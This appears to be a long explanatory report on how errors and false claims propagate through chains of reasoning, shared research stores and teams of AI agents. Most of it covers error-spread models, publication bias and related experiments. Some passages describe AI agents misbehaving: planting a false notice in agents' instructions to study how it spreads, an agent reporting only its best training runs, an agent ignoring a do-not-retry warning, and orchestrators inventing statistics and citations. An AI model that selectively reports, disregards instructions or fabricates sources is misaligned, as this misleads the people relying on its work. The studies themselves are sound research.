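Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove a general version of this for systems that check each step and retry after a rejection. Let α be the highest error rate among accepted results when everything before them is correct, ρ the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and R the number of attempts allowed. All N steps in a chain are then correct with probability at least [(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ. Raising R makes it more likely that an attempt passes, but doesn't lower α. Guaranteeing 95% reliability over 100 steps requires α to be below about 0.05%, over forty times stricter than the 2.2% above.

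The 35% figure applies when mistakes occur independently in each finding. If mistakes cluster in some chains and leave others with none, more than 35% of chains will be sound.

The timing of a check also matters. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), which includes an account of doing mathematics with an AI system, warns that an unchecked wrong result spreads unnoticed and that the contradiction turns up far from its cause. The project's worst setbacks came when a check had been put off.

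### Shared sources and separate supports

Many findings can also depend on a single source. If a hundred unrelated findings each have a 10% chance of failing, ten will fail on average. The average is also ten if all hundred depend on the same earlier finding, which has a 10% chance of failing, and carry no other risk. But the chance that more than twenty fail is less than 0.1% in the first case, while in the second there is a 10% chance that all hundred fail. The average error rate in a shared store therefore gives little idea of how likely a large failure is.

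If a hundred findings share a source, one careful replication of that source can protect them all, whereas a hundred unrelated findings would need a hundred replications. This advantage matters when choosing what to replicate.

Viteri and DeDeo studied 48 mathematical proofs built with Coq, a program that checks proofs. They found that each claim relied on only a few earlier claims, but a small fraction of claims had hundreds of times more influence than average. Relying on those claims was safe because Coq had verified the proofs. If a store of unchecked findings had the same structure, a mistake in one heavily used finding could spoil a great many later ones.

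Extra connections can also protect a claim. A support set is a group of findings that together are enough to justify a claim. Every finding in the set has to be right, so a larger set carries more risk, but a claim with two support sets loses its justification only if both fail. If each set is a single finding with an independent 10% risk of being wrong, both fail 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the 10% risk instead comes from a source both findings share, they fail together 10% of the time, so the second finding adds no protection.

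If each step has error rate ε, a single line of 2k steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)²ᵏ, as Viteri and DeDeo note. Two independent lines of k steps, each enough to establish the conclusion, both fail with probability (1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ)². At a 10% error rate, a ten-step argument fails 65% of the time, while two five-step arguments both fail only 17% of the time.

Most real cases fall between full independence and a common source. If two findings each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09r. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model, measured on forecasting questions. If research errors were as closely correlated, two supporting findings from the same model would both be wrong about 7% of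 the time, compared with 1% if they were independent, so most of the benefit of the second finding would be lost.

### A reproduction number for errors

A disease's basic reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. *Cellular Superspreaders* explains that it is roughly the number of people contacted times the chance of infecting each. A wrong finding has a similar number, R = n × q, where n is how many later findings reuse it and q is the chance that each inherits the error uncorrected. (This R is not the number of retries above.) Later findings that borrowed only an idea from the wrong one, as PCC+ may have done, do not count toward n.

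If five later findings reuse a wrong one and each has a 30% chance of inheriting the error, then R, the average number of findings that inherit the error directly from one unsound finding, is 1.5. If R stays the same, the error reaches an average of 1.5 findings in the first generation, 2.25 in the second and about 58 in the tenth. When R is below one, each generation is smaller on average than the last, but the error can still spoil many findings before it dies out. The average total is R / (1 − R), which is one further unsound finding at R = 0.5 and nineteen at R = 0.95.

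A check that catches 80% of inherited errors cuts R to a fifth, so any error whose R was below five stops multiplying. Keeping errors from multiplying can therefore take much weaker checking than making a hundred-step chain trustworthy.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive a similar threshold for agents that exchange messages in rounds. If every agent reads d others, a rare error spreads to more agents when βd / δ is above one, where β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from one it reads and δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it in a given round. An error lasts 1/δ rounds on average, so βd / δ is again the number of contacts times the chance of transmission. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured values on both sides of one, from 0.86 to 1.21, for agents under attack, depending on which agents read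 which.

A few errors can each spoil many later findings even when the average error spoils less than one. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that large outbreaks can occur even with a reproduction number below one, if some people infect far more others than most do. Suppose a store has 1,000 wrong findings. Ten are each reused in 80 later findings that all inherit the error, and the other 990 are never reused. R, the average number of later findings spoiled by each wrong one, is then only 0.8.

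### Errors that come to light through use

People and agents also have more chances to find a mistake in a popular finding. An agent that builds on the finding may get results that make no sense and go back to see why. If each user has a 10% chance of noticing the mistake, twenty independent users will all miss it only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

This protection is much weaker when users share blind spots. Suppose that half of all mistakes are impossible for any user to notice, while each user has a 20% chance of noticing any of the others. The average chance is still 10%, but all twenty users would miss a mistake about 51% of the time. Even two thousand users would miss half of all mistakes.

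Language models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimated that the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* estimates that ten agents running on the same model are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

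Neither task is much like noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, and some of Kohli's items were ambiguous enough that the human judges disagreed. But better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, all now old, and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. A newer model might make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them with other models.

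Noticing a mistake in one place may not remove it everywhere. Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022), in *Is This Correct?*, modelled this mathematically, with each new finding building on one earlier finding and popular findings attracting more followers. With probability p, whoever adds a finding also traces its ancestry back k steps. If they reach a mistake, they mark every finding on that path from the mistake onwards as false, and nobody builds on those findings again. Other descendants of the mistake stay in use until another trace reaches a false ancestor.

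Ben-Eliezer and colleagues proved that the effects of one wrong finding are certain to die out if at least 6/7 of new findings are traced back at least five steps. If 1/4 or fewer are traced, the effects have some chance of lasting forever, however far back the traces go. The same is true for any share below 1 if traces go back only two steps. The theorems don't settle what happens between 1/4 and 6/7 with deeper traces, so tracing 6/7 of findings may be more than this model requires. Even if only a quarter of new findings are traced, any one connected group of undetected false findings will almost certainly shrink as a share of the store when the traces go back at least 26 steps.

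*Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2023) extended the model to findings with several parents, meaning the earlier findings they depend on. A finding with more parents is exposed to more mistakes, but there are also more paths by which a check can reach those mistakes. If every finding has at least three parents, two-step checks can be enough, provided they are frequent. Errors can still survive whenever the share of new findings that are checked is smaller than the share that introduce a mistake. With a 10% error rate, for example, checking 5% of new findings cannot guarantee that errors die out.

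Brandenberger and colleagues also allowed for checks that sometimes miss a mistake. A check that is made 90% of the time and catches 80% of mistakes works like a perfect check made 72% of the time. This assumes the misses are independent. If every agent misses the same kind of mistake, mistakes of that kind will survive any number of checks.

### True conclusions from wrong findings

The chain calculation gives the chance that a conclusion's whole justification is sound, which is lower than the chance that the conclusion is true. Suppose a chain of ten findings answers a yes-or-no question, and an unsound chain still reaches the right answer half the time. The chain is sound only 35% of the time, but its answer is right about 67% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that a later step can also repair an earlier mistake.

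Citation counts can exaggerate the damage too. In *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, van der Vet and Nijveen (2016) traced citations of a 2012 *Nature* paper which claimed that blocking a protein called sirtuin-2 prevents one form of cell death. The paper was retracted in 2014 after several groups failed to reproduce the result. By March 2015, 1,626 articles cited it directly or through other papers, but only 57 of them cited it directly. Most of the 57 repeated the result, and only two indicated that it was in doubt. Van der Vet and Nijveen also read the ten indirectly citing articles that mentioned the relevant terms, and found no trace of the retracted result.

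Even articles that cited the paper directly may not have depended on it. In original research articles, most of the citations were in the introduction or discussion, and only three were in a results section. But the network was barely two years old, and a claim can spread much further, as the β amyloid claim in Greenberg's study did through review articles. Two later papers, by researchers involved in neither the original work nor the failed replication, suggested that the *Nature* result was right.

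## When does a community come to treat a false claim as fact?

A community can come to accept a false claim even if no study copies another's mistake. This can happen when several teams test the same idea and a few get a positive result by chance. If the teams that find nothing don't report it, readers see only the positive results.

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) uses a mathematical model of how claims become accepted as fact to examine whether the replication crisis means that many accepted facts are false. It does not necessarily mean this, because a field usually requires several supporting studies before it treats a claim as settled. The model shows when that requirement keeps a field from accepting false claims and when it fails.

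### How the model works

The claim is either true or false, and the community starts with some degree of belief in it, such as 50%. Researchers test it again and again. If the claim is false, each test has a probability *a* of coming out positive anyway. If it is true, each test has a probability *b* of missing the effect, so the power is 1 − *b*. Journals publish every positive result but only a share *s* of the null ones. (Positive results can go unpublished too, but only the ratio of the two publication rates matters.)

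Among published tests of a false claim, the share with positive results is therefore *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*). As *s* approaches 0, this share approaches 100%.

Readers see only the published studies. After each one, they update their belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that the claim is true by how many times as likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They know the error rates but assume that journals publish every study. Once their belief in the claim passes an upper threshold, such as 99.9%, they accept it as fact and testing stops. If their belief falls below a lower threshold, such as 0.1%, they drop the claim.

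Nissen and colleagues found that true claims are almost always accepted as fact, however many null results go unreported. Whether false claims are accepted depends heavily on how likely null results are to be reported relative to positive ones. With a 5% false positive rate, 60% power and strict thresholds, a false claim is likely to be accepted as fact unless null results are at least a fifth as likely to be reported as positive ones.

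### A worked example

Suppose tests have a 5% false positive rate and 80% power. A positive result is then 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (80% against 5%), and a null result is 4.75 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true (95% against 20%). Each result multiplies the odds by one of these ratios, which is the same as adding to or subtracting from the log odds. A belief of 50% has log odds of zero, each positive result adds ln 16, or 2.77, and each null result subtracts ln 4.75, or 1.56. Three positive results in a row raise belief from 50% to 99.98%.

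Suppose the claim is false and researchers test it 1,000 times. About 50 tests come out positive and 950 null. If all the results are published, 5% of the published studies are positive, and the average study changes the log odds by 0.05 × 2.77 − 0.95 × 1.56 = −1.34. If only a tenth of the null results are published, readers see 50 positive studies and 95 null ones, and the average change is close to zero. If only a twentieth of the null results are published, positive studies slightly outnumber null ones, and the average change is +0.66.

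| Null results published | Positive share of published studies | Average change in log odds per study | Chance that readers accept the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | −1.34 | 0.02% |
| One in 5 | 21% | −0.66 | 6% |
| One in 10 | 34% | −0.06 | 43% |
| One in 20 | 51% | +0.66 | 91% |

The last column is based on a starting belief of 50% and thresholds of 0.1% and 99.9%. At every rate in the table, readers accept a true claim more than 99.9% of the time.

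More research tends to expose the false claim while the average change is negative, but tends to make the claim more credible once the change turns positive, even though every published study is honest. The sign changes when about 9.4% of null results are published. Just above that point, the average change is so small that the outcome depends on chance, so readers still accept 43% of false claims when 10% of null results are published.

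Demanding more evidence can make a community more likely to accept a false claim when few null results are published. If only 5% are published, raising the acceptance threshold from 90% to 99.9%, and lowering the rejection threshold to match, increases the chance of accepting a false claim from about 73% to 91%. With lax thresholds, a couple of early null results can be enough for readers to reject the claim, whereas strict thresholds make them wait for more published studies, which on average favor it.

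Some real literatures seem to be near or beyond the tipping point. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative. Another five negative trials were published with a positive spin. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used data from about 100,000 political science articles to estimate that significant results are ten to a hundred times more likely to be published than null ones. Null results would then be published at 1% to 10% of the rate of significant ones, and almost all of that range is below the worked example's tipping point of 9.4%.

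The tipping point also moves if tests are less reliable than they look. If researchers try several analyses and report only the best, the true false positive rate might be 25% while readers still assume 5%. At least 59% of null results would then have to be published to keep the average change negative. An agent that submits the best of many near-identical training runs, as some did in InnovationEval, creates the same problem.

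### Why some false claims fail anyway

The model leaves out several factors that help prevent false claims from becoming accepted as fact. Researchers often lose interest in a claim before settling it, so many false claims may be abandoned. Accepted facts also have to fit together, and a false one eventually conflicts with others. And when an effect could go in either direction, false positives will point both ways, which a meta-analysis can detect.

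Null results on a claim may also become easier to publish once people believe it, because they are then surprising. For example, early papers on whether animals prefer symmetrical mates all reported strong associations, and null results appeared in growing numbers later. Nissen and colleagues added this effect to the model by letting *s*, the share of null results that are published, rise with belief until it reaches 100% for a claim that everyone accepts. Readers then accepted markedly fewer false claims, though still some. A store that cannot record everything could likewise make sure to record null results on its most trusted findings.

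### What a shared store lets through

In a shared store, *s* depends on what agents write down and what other agents retrieve. Karpathy's AutoResearch, a popular program in which an agent repeatedly edits a training script and keeps whatever improves the score, separates successes from failures by design. gu-log's *How Karpathy's Autoresearch Actually Works* (2026) explains that the program's Git history stores the winning versions, while a results file outside that history records crashes and failed attempts. This is reasonable for one agent working overnight, because it has both records. But another agent that received only the Git history would see a series of improvements and not how many attempts they took.

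Search can hide null results that agents did log. If agents log half of their null results, and a search returns a null result a fifth as often as a positive one, the effective *s* is 10%, even though the store itself looks quite balanced. Similarity search could easily have this bias, because an agent usually searches for the idea it is trying to get to work, and a report of that idea working is likely to use similar words.

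Agents can also fail to read what the store contains. In *Organon* (2026), an agent compiled the first line of each report into a memory of earlier attempts for later workers. Every report opened with the same line about verification, so the memory held no useful information until the agent switched to the line describing the change.

The problem gets worse when many agents test the same idea at the same time. Suppose sixty agents each test a useless idea with a 5% false positive rate. On average, three will get a positive result, and the chance of at least three is 58%. If the store keeps only positive results, three are enough to raise a trusting reader's confidence in the idea from 50% to 99.98%. People could make the same mistake, but sixty human laboratories would seldom choose the same experiment in the same week.

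Agents' tests of a claim might not be independent. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their nine automated alignment researchers tended to converge on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own labels, unless they were assigned different directions. The team given different directions explored more and made faster progress. Agents running on the same language model may also share a bug that makes a useless idea look good. The model of how claims become accepted treats each test as independent, so it would count sixty positive results from that bug as sixty separate successes.

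### The null result gap

Agents also read human papers, where many null results are already missing. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes measuring the resulting distortion by the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share of those same hypotheses that are true or replicate. Chauhan estimates the gap at about 0.60 in drug discovery, 0.56 in psychology and 0.35 in cancer biology.

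The psychology estimate is 92% minus the 36% replication rate that the Open Science Collaboration found. Chauhan assumes the 92% figure, which matches a 2010 analysis of psychology and psychiatry papers described in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*. The Open Science Collaboration used a different sample, in which 97% of the original results were significant. Using 97% would make the gap 0.61 instead of 0.56, so the mismatch matters little here.

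The other two estimates are less reliable. The one for drug discovery is based largely on Begley and Ellis's attempt to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies. Chauhan reports 11 successes, but there were six, or 11%. The estimate for cancer biology is based on the replications by Errington and colleagues. Both estimates therefore draw on laboratory cancer research, yet they differ by 0.25, and Chauhan does not show how either number follows from the counts. If the literature had presented all 97 effects in the Errington project as successes, a 43% replication rate would give a gap of 0.57 instead of 0.35. Chauhan describes the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and says the three fields are not representative of science.

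A bigger problem is that the gap measures overclaiming among published hypotheses and misses unpublished null results. Imagine a field that tests 100 ideas, gets positive results for the ten true ones and null results for the other 90, and publishes everything. The literature presents 10% of the ideas as successful and 10% are true, so the gap is zero. If the field instead publishes only the positive results, both shares become 100% and the gap is still zero. A large gap is worth knowing about, but it could arise simply because a field's studies are poor.

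Chauhan then argues that AI systems amplify the gap by a factor of about 2.18, because retrieval, writing and automated review favour positive evidence by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 respectively. These multipliers are loosely based on related research, and nobody measured them in a working research agent. Chauhan's definition also requires each multiplier to be at least one, so the calculation could never show that a system reduces the bias, though an agent that searched specifically for failed replications might well reduce it.

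Many papers supported ego depletion, the idea that using self-control temporarily weakens it, before a large preregistered replication found little evidence for the effect. Chauhan points out that an agent that retrieved only the older papers could propose a new study of ego depletion without fabricating anything, and an automated reviewer might praise the proposal as well supported.

### If software logs every run

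Software can record every run automatically, without the agent needing an incentive to report it, which removes much of the problem of unreported null results among human researchers. In the survey *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, 69% of researchers who had null results worth sharing but had not tried to publish them worried that journals would be unlikely to accept them, and 32% saw no incentive.

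A complete log also lets readers see how much is missing elsewhere and correct for it. In the worked example, where a twentieth of null results are published, an informed reader would multiply the odds that the claim is true by only 1.9 for each published positive result, instead of 16. For each published null result, the reader would divide the odds by about 39, instead of 4.75, because when so few null results are published, each one is strong evidence that many others were not.

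Failed attempts can be directly useful too. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tested agents on three new wave-simulation problems, with and without records of earlier attempts. The agents solved none of the problems without the records, one with only the 15 positive records, and all three with only the 43 negative ones. Three problems are too few to show how large the benefit is. The negative records may have helped so much because they described where methods break, and a method that works on one set of equations often breaks on another.

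Still, a log can only include tests that someone chose to run. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 language models propose hypotheses for research puzzles taken from scientists' own papers. The scientists had predicted that there would be no effect in just 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had made such a prediction, none of the models did.

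Recording everything also brings in null results from experiments that failed to run properly. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 automated experiments on Amazon's book recommendations. Problems such as crashes and timeouts ruined 18% of the runs on one system. In the worst series on the other system, 11 of 30 runs failed because the scoring program could not finish in time. A log that recorded only "no improvement" would make those 11 runs look like evidence against ideas that nobody had tested.

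Failures that produce false null results can lead a community to reject a true claim. Publication bias partly protects true claims because it hides false null results along with correct ones. If a store reports every result and readers assume 80% power, each result lowers the log odds of a true claim, on average, once the real power falls below about 36%. That would happen if bugs caused a little over half of otherwise sound tests to come out null.

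If agents drop a good idea by mistake, they may not return to it and discover the error. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a system for agents that search for information together, strengthens its "do not retry" guidance as failures repeat. This rule makes sense for a web page that won't load, but in a research store it could turn one recurring bug into a firm warning against a good idea. But agents do not always obey such warnings. One of the Amazon agents retested a 100-epoch training run at least six times, although its instructions included a warning that this length caused overfitting and should not be tried again.

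Better records of failed attempts would help. Wang's records must state whether the code, the method, the measurement or the hypothesis failed, and whether the result contradicted the idea or was inconclusive. A separate agent writes each record from the files left by the attempt, so the agent that failed does not report on its own failure. But the agent writing the record can still mistake a bug for evidence against the idea.

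Even a well-run experiment can produce a null result that provides little evidence. Suppose a new prompting method raises true accuracy from 75% to 77%, and an agent compares it with the old one using 500 separate problems for each. The test has only about an 11% chance of finding a significant difference. If the two methods score the same, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still runs from about −5 to +5 points. If the agent logs this result as "no effect", it records a false claim that the data don't support, and others may then use that claim to rule the method out.

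Researchers can support a claim of no meaningful effect with an equivalence test, as Bao and colleagues did for their own null results. This means choosing the smallest effect that would matter, then running two one-sided tests, one to rule out an increase that large and one to rule out a decrease that large. In the prompting example, ruling out a two-point difference in either direction would take at least 2,500 problems per method, even if the two methods scored the same.

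## Do errors grow or fade as AI agents reuse each other's results?

Published experiments on teams of AI agents appear to contradict each other. In some, errors grow up to seventeenfold or reach every agent, while in another they shrink by about a third as work passes along a chain. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things as errors: failed tasks, wasted work, agents that repeat a false claim, or unsupported statements in a final answer. One of these can rise while another falls. The experiments also differ in how many agents see the same mistake and how much those agents already know about the subject.

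### Failed tasks and wasted work

The seventeenfold figure comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compares single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, including financial research, web searches, fixing software and crafting items in Minecraft. The agents ran on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget.

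Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of team, usually with three working agents. In an independent team, the agents never saw each other's work, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team had a lead agent that assigned work and cross-checked the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debated as equals. A hybrid team had a lead agent, but the others could also message each other directly.

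Task-level error amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. If a single agent fails 50% of its tasks and a team fails 60%, the amplification is 1.2. Trace-level error amplification is meant to measure the extra work that arises when coordination between agents goes wrong. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the text of each run's record, on a scale where a single agent scores 1.

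| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized team | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralized team | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The task-level figures here follow from the completion rates. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 in their text, but only the independent teams have figures that high. The teams whose agents communicated failed about as often as a single agent.

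The trace-level figure of 17.2 comes from the independent teams, whose agents never read each other's work, so no false claim could pass from one agent to another. The figure probably reflects duplicated effort and mistakes that nobody corrected. It doesn't mean that false claims became 17 times as common. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for efficiency and other features of the teams, trace-level amplification on its own had no significant relationship with performance.

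Even the task-level ratio can rise without any false claim spreading. On the Minecraft tasks, independent teams failed 1.92 times as often as single agents. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns. The centralized teams, which also did badly, used up much of their budget by assigning one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. On the financial tasks, where agents could research different parts of a question separately, centralized teams failed 0.57 times as often as single agents.

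Kim and colleagues also found that teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. The reduction was largest on the financial tasks, at 31.4%, because numbers in a fixed format are easy to verify. But hybrid teams made more calculation errors than single agents, which Kim and colleagues attribute to rounding errors passing from one agent to the next.

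Teams that check can therefore make fewer factual errors without completing more tasks. One likely reason is that coordination takes extra turns. Centralized teams averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, so they had less of the shared budget for each turn.

The penalty for working independently may also be shrinking. Kim and colleagues later repeated the web-search test with three newer models. A team of GPT-5.2 agents working independently still did worse than a single agent, but teams using Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash did slightly better than a single agent.

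### A false notice that reached every agent

A more direct way to study how errors spread is to plant a false claim and record which agents adopt it. Xie and colleagues, who derived the threshold for agents that exchange messages in rounds, tried this with six popular software frameworks for building agent teams. They gave the first agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice saying that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as adopting the notice if its output repeated or relied on it without rejecting it.

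In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but this did not reliably stop the spread. In chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, the notice advanced one agent at a time. In star-shaped teams, it spread to all the workers at once after the manager adopted it. In mesh-shaped teams, where agents broadcast to each other, it reached nearly every agent within three message steps.

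Xie and colleagues then fitted their equations to the spread of errors in four network shapes. In the best fit, an agent had between a 0 and 2.5% chance of dropping the error in a given round. When agents drop errors this rarely, even a modest chance of passing one on is enough for it to spread. By the end, the error had reached between 82% and 100% of agents, depending on the network shape.

The infection rate also depended on where the error started. In the two star-shaped frameworks, it was 100% when the error began with the manager, but only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other when it began with a worker. A worker's error could spread only if the manager accepted it. A heavily used finding in a shared store is positioned like the manager, because many agents read it directly.

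These experiments probably overstate how readily agents believe each other. Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, which agents are supposed to follow. In a separate test, they sent a bare false claim as an ordinary message to teams working on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge questions. In nearly every combination of task and framework, the claim made it into at most about 12% of final outputs. The main exception was one framework on multi-step mathematics, at 46.7%.

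One test counts agents that adopt a claim and the other counts final outputs that contain it, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that a claim's apparent authority makes a large difference. A finding in a shared store probably falls between the two. Agents don't have to obey it, but they receive it as completed research, often with numbers and a description of the method.

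Xie and colleagues also argue that errors get harder to reverse as a project continues. They intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step and found 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work, respectively. However, they counted work contaminated before each intervention, which would grow with time even if agents accepted every correction immediately. The result supports checking early, but it doesn't show that agents resist correction.

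### A chain in which errors faded

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question. Each later agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into individual factual claims, compared each claim with a list of reference facts, and also had a language model judge it. The resulting hallucination score runs from 0, when all of an answer's claims have good support, to 1, when none do. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to about 0.352 for the second and 0.272 for the third.

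Over the same three steps, though, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. To find out why, Jamshidi and colleagues matched the claims in each answer with those in the next.

| What happened to a claim at the next agent | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed wrong | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| The agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
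| It had been right, but the agent distorted or removed it | 3.8% |
| Its meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Over half of the claims improved, so much of the decline in the hallucination score reflects real correction. But agents also removed material, including some that was true. Removing a true detail can lower the hallucination score while making the answer less informative, because the scoring method counts a claim as unsupported if it has no close match among the reference facts, even if it is correct.

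The agents also ran on different models. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third in the main experiment. If LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, the score would fall along the chain even if no agent corrected another's work.

Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six possible orders of the models. Final hallucination scores, where lower is better, were 0.263 and 0.271 for chains ending with LLaMA and 0.326 and 0.338 for those ending with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3 still did better at the end of a chain than at the beginning, where it averaged about 0.418. This suggests that a little over half of the decline came from revising earlier answers and the rest from the choice of the last model. The chains ending with GPT-5.3 had the worst hallucination scores but were also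 the most accurate, at 0.789 and 0.791.

The subjects were well known, which may also have helped. An agent revising an answer about photosynthesis can compare it with what it learned in training, but to check a new research finding it would have to examine the evidence or rerun the experiment. Even among these familiar topics, the average score ranged from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes.

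### One agent's mistake or everyone's

The number of agents that see an error can matter more than how their team is arranged. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave teams of agents questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen models and six arrangements: a sequence, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. They ran each question with and without a planted factual error, which was either in material that all the agents shared or seen by only one agent.

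Averaged over the six arrangements, a shared error reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error that only one agent saw reduced it by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents still had a correct version of the material and could work out the answer from that.

The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points of accuracy when all the agents saw the same planted error. The loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop.

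Yu and colleagues then asked whether measurements of individual agents could predict how an error would affect a whole team. Their model, REPA, compares paired runs with and without an error and scores how much each agent's input and output change. The scores cover four kinds of problem: factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. With f as the list of changes in the original material and in the messages an agent reads, REPA uses two equations for each agent:

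x_in = A f

x_out = M x_in

Here x_in and x_out are the changes in the agent's input and output. The matrix A describes how changes in what the agent receives combine in its input, and M describes how the agent responds. After estimating both matrices for every agent, REPA uses each agent's predicted output to help predict the next agent's input. The total effect on the final answer is the sum of the effects along every route the error can take through the team, and each route's effect is the product of the responses along it.

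An error can grow overall even when every agent weakens it. As a simplified example with one kind of error, suppose each agent passes on 60% of any error it receives. After three agents in a row, about 22% of the error is left (0.6³). Now suppose the first agent's output goes to five agents, and a final agent reads all five of their outputs. Each route still carries about 22% of the original error, but if the effects simply add up, the total is 108% of the original.

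REPA was good at ranking which conditions would be most vulnerable. Its predicted rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ones, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler model that related the original error to the final answer without including the steps between. REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the simpler model's 0.25 to 0.26. REPA may therefore help someone choose between arrangements, but it cannot yet reliably estimate how far a mistake will spread.

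If a wrong finding ranks near the top of a research archive's search results for a popular subject, agents that never communicate may all start from it. They would then resemble the teams that saw a shared error, even though each agent appeared to be working alone.

### Where errors in finished reports began

Planted errors are easy to follow, but they don't show how often natural errors come from earlier agents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced mistakes backwards through Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, three open-source systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. In each system, some agents search for pages, others write notes on the findings, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. The researchers gave each system 20 tasks.

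They first looked for sentences in the final report that needed a citation but whose cited sources did not support them. For each one, they checked whether the orchestrator's input supported the sentence and whether the orchestrator had carried over the right citations. If either check failed, they attributed the error to the orchestrator. If both passed, they moved back to the agent that had written the supporting passage and repeated the test until they found a failure or reached an original web page.

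Most of the errors began at the last stage. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of them in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. The remaining errors in MS-Agent came from the agent that wrote the report's chapters.

Many of these errors were citation problems rather than false claims. In AI-Q, 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation problems, such as omitting a source that was in the notes. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of web pages. Only about 11% of the errors in MS-Agent's final reports were claims that lacked support in the material the agent had read, compared with 31% in AI-Q and 95% in TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often made up precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them. It ran on gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model than the other systems' orchestrators used, which may explain the difference.

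Some invented claims passed between agents. In one case, a search agent made up a claim, and the note-writing agent and the orchestrator repeated it. But such errors were uncommon among those that Hirsch and colleagues traced. Of roughly 236 errors in AI-Q's final reports, about 13 were claims that the note-writing agent had invented.

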